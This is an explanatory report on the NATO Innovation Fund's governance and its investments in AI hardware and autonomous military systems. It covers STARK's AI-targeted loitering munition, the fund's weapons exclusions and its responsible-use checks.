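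In the press, however, Sraders and Pratty (2025), in *Nato Innovation Fund chair Klaus Hommels steps down following criticism*, connected the move to the shared companies and to Lakestar's fundraising. In December Dharampal-Hornby and Lewin wrote that Hommels had changed roles "following questions around potential conflicts of interest". Lunden saw Murray's appointment as a further step towards independence from such questions. Lakestar's partners have personally invested in Lunden's outlet, Resilience Media, as Sawers disclosed in 2026.

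"Following" means that Hommels left after the criticism, not necessarily because of it. The criticism probably contributed, since several of Sifted's sources had predicted his departure three months earlier. But Hommels also had his own reasons to leave. In an open letter that October, *Patient. Principled. Founder-centric*, he told Lakestar's investors and founders that he wanted to give his "undivided attention" to getting returns from its existing companies. The firm would raise no more generalist funds but would keep investing in defence.

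The move ended his formal say in who became a partner. He kept a title at the fund and gained a position on a council whose members include NATO's deputy secretary general, Radmila Šekerinska, and one of its two top military commanders, Admiral Pierre Vandier. The council's tasks are to help portfolio companies form industrial alliances, track Europe's progress in building military capacity, and press governments for policies that would speed it up. The NATO Innovation Fund's *Dr. Klaus Hommels* lists his positions at the council and at Lakestar together, as does a 2026 speaker biography from the startup festival Bits & Pretzels. The title can therefore still help Lakestar, although it carries less authority than the chair did.

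### The TYTAN round

In April 2026 the fund and the investment firm Armira co-led a €30 million round for TYTAN Technologies, which makes interceptor drones. According to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on TYTAN’s €30 Million Series A* (2026), Lakestar was already an investor in TYTAN and joined this round too.

Of the five shared companies, TYTAN most resembles the hypothetical example. Lakestar already owned shares, and the NATO fund then helped lead the round, which normally means negotiating the price. Latham & Watkins gave no valuation, so it is unclear whether Lakestar's stake gained value. Hommels had left the board more than six months earlier, and the fund does not describe its advisory council as having a say in investments. The round is therefore weak evidence of a continuing conflict over deals.

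The council's other work is more relevant to TYTAN. When announcing the council, the fund put Europe's shortage of interceptor drones at 50,000 and promised that the council would help young companies in this field increase production. If Hommels persuades governments to buy these drones faster, the alliance, the NATO fund and Lakestar could all benefit. Their interests would diverge if a government had to choose between TYTAN and a competitor that Lakestar does not own.

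The NATO fund had its own connection to TYTAN through OTB Ventures, another existing investor, which the fund backs. Depending on which of OTB's funds held the shares, the governments may already have indirectly owned a small part of TYTAN when their fund negotiated the price of new shares. This could have happened under any chair, because a fund that invests in both startups and other venture funds will sometimes buy into a company it already partly owns.

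## Which AI and autonomous systems has the fund backed, and within what limits?

The NATO Innovation Fund has backed makers of AI chips, ground robots, surveillance drones and interceptor drones, as well as STARK, a German company whose attack drone uses AI for targeting. The fund's published exclusions permit all of these investments, because the only weapons they rule out are those that international law prohibits. The STARK investment is harder to reconcile with statements that the fund does not invest in ammunition manufacturers and that it backs technology with civilian as well as military uses. The fund does not appear to have explained publicly how the investment fits with either statement.

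### Thirty investments and €1.52 billion of other people's money

By mid-2026 the NATO Innovation Fund had made more than 30 investments and attracted €1.52 billion of co-investment, according to its home page. Those investments probably include both startups and venture funds, since the fund's *Statement on principal adverse impacts of investment decisions on sustainability factors* (2026) covers 18 companies and nine venture funds for 2025.

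Co-investment is the money that other investors put into a company alongside the fund. A high total shows that private investors want to own the same companies, but not that the fund persuaded them to invest. In June 2026, for example, STARK raised €500 million in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund, two large American venture firms that would probably have invested without the fund. If the €1.52 billion includes this round, one deal accounts for up to a third of it. The fund does not explain how it calculates the total.

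Co-investment also doesn't measure profit or whether armed forces use the products. Giedrimas Jeglinskas, a former NATO assistant secretary general, would judge the fund by whether its investments "find their way into the defense capabilities of allies", which he thought would probably take ten years (Hammer, 2024, *NATO venture capital fund makes first investments to boost defense tech*).

The size of the fund's stakes is mostly unknown. Its announcements tend to give the total raised in a round, not the fund's share. Sifted's *€1bn Nato Innovation Fund announces its first startup and VC fund investments* (2024) reports that Chris O'Connor, then a partner, declined to say how much of the €1 billion the fund had used.

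### Chips and optical links

Fractile, a London company, was among the fund's first investments in June 2024. It designs chips that run large AI models faster and with less energy. A language model processes billions of stored numbers for each word it produces, so faster hardware makes every answer cheaper.

CamGraPhIC makes optical interconnects, which carry data between chips as light. The largest AI models run on many chips at once, and exchanging data between them takes time and energy. The NATO Innovation Fund's *News & Insights* describes uses for the technology in both AI and mobile networks.

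These two companies fit the dual-use description easily, since a commercial data centre and a defence ministry could buy the same hardware. Neither is among the five companies the fund highlights on its home page as having moved "from investment to real world capability".

The fund's membership may help explain why it has backed AI hardware and machines but not a leading developer of AI models. Lunden pointed out that France is arguably the only European country with its own large AI model company. The fund cannot invest there directly.

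### Robots and surveillance drones

ARX Robotics makes ground robots for military, commercial and humanitarian work. The fund first invested in mid-2024, when the company raised a €9 million seed round. The fund called the robots autonomous in its 2024 announcement but did not explain how much they can do without an operator.

Tekever's surveillance drones are the fund's clearest example of a product in wide military use. The fund first invested in the company in November 2024 and did so again in May 2025, when Tekever's valuation passed £1 billion (NATO Innovation Fund, 2025). By then, the drones had flown more than 10,000 combat hours. The fund's home page now lists more than 50,000 operational hours. Lunden reported that by November 2026 Tekever had raised a further $580 million and was expanding into Denmark.

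An unarmed surveillance drone can find a target for someone else's missile, so a fund that avoided every weapons maker could still play a part in attacks. In its 2025 announcement, the NATO Innovation Fund credited Tekever's drones with helping to destroy more than £3 billion of Russian equipment, including two S-400 air defence systems.

The fund also backs Kraken, which makes uncrewed boats for navies, and Isar Aerospace, which makes rockets and is not an AI company. The fund says Isar's rocket was the first privately funded European rocket to reach orbit.

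### Interceptors and attack drones

The fund co-led an April 2026 funding round for TYTAN, which makes drones that stop other drones in flight. In July 2026 the NATO Innovation Fund (2026) announced an investment in Greenjets, which makes drone engines. Patrick Schneider-Sikorsky, a partner, said then that propulsion determines whether an interceptor can catch a target flying at 500 km/h. A human operator has very little time to react at that speed, so automated tracking is likely to be valuable too.

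STARK's main product, Virtus, is a loitering munition, a drone that can wait over an area until it has a target, then fly into the target and explode. It takes off vertically, carries a 5 kg warhead, and uses onboard AI for targeting and navigation, according to Vestbee's *German startup Stark raises $62M led by Sequoia Capital* (2025). The $62 million round, in August 2025, valued the company at about $500 million, and Resilience Media named the NATO fund among the investors.

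In February 2026 STARK won a contract worth roughly €269 million to supply Virtus to the German armed forces, according to Großwald's *Berlin Drone-Maker STARK Raises €500m at a €3.5bn-Plus Valuation*. The June round valued the company at more than €3.5 billion, at least seven times its valuation ten months earlier, so the fund has probably made a large gain on paper. STARK plans to spend more than 80 per cent of the new money on research and manufacturing, and to produce thousands of drones a month.

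### How the weapons rule changed

The fund's written rule on weapons has become stricter since 2024, while its investments have moved closer to weapons.

| Date | Rule or investment |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | The published exclusions name no weapons |
| June and November 2024 | Sifted reports that the fund does not invest in ammunition manufacturers |
| June 2025 | The published exclusions cover weapons that international law prohibits |
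| August 2025 | The fund invests in STARK |
| March 2026 | Lunden reports that the fund is not backing purely defence startups "for the time being" |
| June 2026 | The fund restates the 2025 exclusion and invests in STARK again |

The NATO Innovation Fund's *Sustainability related disclosures required for Article 8 funds* (2024) lists fracking, tar sands, thermal coal, alcohol, gambling and pornography as exclusions. The fund evidently had other, unlisted limits, because Hammer reported a month later that it had restrictions on investing directly in weapons technology.

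By 2 June 2025 the NATO Innovation Fund had added a clause to its disclosures that ruled out investing, directly or indirectly, in companies whose "primary activity" is making or trading weapons prohibited by international law. The fund named cluster bombs, anti-personnel mines, and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It calls its exclusion criteria "binding" but applies them on a "best-efforts basis", which is a weaker promise. Read literally, the clause would not cover a company that made banned weapons as a sideline.

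STARK is well within this limit, because a drone with a conventional warhead is legal, and using AI in targeting does not change that. The NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026) aligns the fund with principles agreed under a UN weapons convention. These principles affirm that the laws of war apply fully to lethal autonomous weapons, but do not prohibit such weapons.

The 2024 statement about ammunition is much harder to reconcile with Virtus. The fund may have meant only shells and cartridges, or it may distinguish between companies that make explosives and companies that buy them. STARK has said that it "invested in thousands of warheads" for its loitering munition, which suggests that it buys at least some of them. But this distinction is slight, because the drone is a munition that destroys itself in the attack. It seems more likely that the fund dropped or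 loosened the 2024 limit before August 2025.

In *Responsible Investing in Defence, Security and Resilience* (Murray, Schneider-Sikorsky and Latham, January 2025), the fund's leaders had already urged banks and pension funds to drop blanket exclusions of defence companies. They predicted that future forces would depend on large numbers of uncrewed systems, because expensive tanks, ships and aircraft are vulnerable to cheap drones and slow to replace.

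That September, when Fiona Murray became chair, the NATO Innovation Fund (2025) said it would work to "close critical capability gaps". The partners it had hired that summer had industrial experience. They included Ulrich Quay, whose death the fund has since announced. An investment in mass-produced attack drones fits this emphasis on capability gaps and industry.

### Is STARK dual-use?

In its June 2026 disclosures, the NATO Innovation Fund still described its strategy as investing in technology "primarily geared for commercial markets" that also has potential defence uses. That same month, it announced its second investment in STARK. In the announcement, the NATO Innovation Fund (2026) discussed electronic warfare, production and the loitering munition programme, but did not mention civilian customers or products. Schneider-Sikorsky praised STARK for "delivering technology that NATO nations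 actually need".

STARK does not seem primarily commercial, though some of its navigation software might have civilian uses. A better defence is that the strategy describes the portfolio as a whole. In its statement on adverse impacts, the fund said its investments are "primarily focused" on dual-use technology, which allows exceptions. If so, Lunden's report in March that startups "need to have dual-use strategies" was too absolute, since the fund had already owned part of STARK for about seven months.

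### Who checks for responsible use?

NATO governments adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. Systems should be lawful, leave humans clearly responsible, be understandable and traceable, work reliably within defined uses, be governable, and avoid unintended bias. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways.

The principles guide portfolio companies but do not bind them. They are commitments by governments, and the fund promises to invest in companies "guided by" them. The fund must follow its own procedure, which is to assess each company before investing, agree an action plan with it, and review its progress every year. If a breach looks unavoidable, the committees that take over must act in "the best interest of the Fund". The published procedure does not oblige them to refuse the investment or sell the shares.

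The five parts of the assessment cover the technology's usefulness to the alliance, its chances of commercial success, the company's leadership, the risks of harm, and compliance with NATO's principles and international law. The fund also checks compliance with the EU's AI Act, but that law exempts systems used only for military purposes.

Brooke Latham, the head of sustainability, leads this work. In the investment firm StepStone's podcast *Responsible use in DUT and defense investing* (2025), she said she would assess a drone by asking where its training data came from and whether the data resembled the conditions in which the drone would fly. She would also look at how the company tests the drone, records and fixes problems, and trains operators. There may be little time to train operators in Ukraine, so the company has to adapt the training.

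These questions are sensible, and much better than asking a startup whether it has an ethics policy, but they do not settle how much autonomy a weapon may have. When the interviewer asked about people being left out of targeting decisions, Latham said the debate was moving towards "human judgment" and accountability for lethal force. She did not say that the fund requires a person to approve each strike. NATO's principles do not require this either, and call only for "appropriate human-machine interaction".

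The fund does not appear to have published this assessment of STARK. It promises to include responsible use in its annual reporting, and the summary of its June 2026 disclosures mentions "artificial intelligence indicators", but the detailed list in the same document contains none about AI. The fund's statement for 2025 reports 0 per cent exposure to controversial weapons, but this figure covers only mines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons, so an AI-guided attack drone would not affect it.

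### The dispute over dual-use investing

Nicola Sinclair, a Royal Air Force veteran, told Sifted in 2024 that some defence investors see dual-use investing as a "cop out" and think investors who insist on civilian uses are "not really supporting the mission". Sinclair was herself raising a dual-use fund, Twin Track Ventures, which the NATO Innovation Fund later backed.

Opponents of the arms industry object that the label makes weapons investment sound harmless. ImpactAlpha's *Why more responsible investors are needed in defense VC investing* reports that they accuse investors of using terms such as "dual use" to avoid discussing ethics. The STARK investment gives both groups some support, because the fund was willing to back a weapons maker, as the first group wanted, but still described its strategy in mainly commercial terms, as the opponents might have expected.

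The main argument for dual use is that it helps startups survive. Military purchasing can take many years, and a startup that sells to civilian customers in the meantime can pay its staff and depends less on one ministry's budget. Some companies have an obvious civilian market. iCOMAT, another of the fund's holdings, makes lightweight carbon-fibre structures that could go into either commercial or military aircraft.

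The dual-use label has also helped companies get finance. Murray and her co-authors described startups struggling to open bank accounts because they served defence customers. Until 2024 the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, financed dual-use companies only if they expected more than half of their revenue to come from civilian customers, so founders who wanted its money had good reason to emphasise civilian sales.

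The argument that a European defence startup needs civilian customers to survive was stronger in 2023 but no longer holds. The bank has dropped its requirement, and STARK won its first contract within nine months of its founding and a very large one within about two years. Few startups will match that, and a company that sells only weapons is still at risk if governments cut their orders.

### Helping companies win military contracts

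The fund also tries to shorten the wait for military orders. Its adoption team, the Mission Platform Group, helps startups deal with defence ministries, protect their technology and keep it in service. O'Connor told Hammer that young companies are mostly "completely overwhelmed" by government and have "no idea" how to approach it. John Ridge, who leads the team, is a former director of innovation at Britain's defence ministry. The fund has set up a team in Poland to encourage adoption across Central and Eastern Europe.

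The fund reports more than 100 "adoption campaigns" on its home page, but it does not define a campaign or say how many led to a contract. Its best-known successes are also hard to attribute to the team. Ridge said he had admired Tekever since his time at the ministry, and that it had become one of the most successful suppliers of drones to Ukraine through a British government task force. Tekever had been working with Ukrainian forces for more than two years before the fund invested. STARK won its German contract after the fund first invested, but the fund did not claim in its June announcement to have helped win it.
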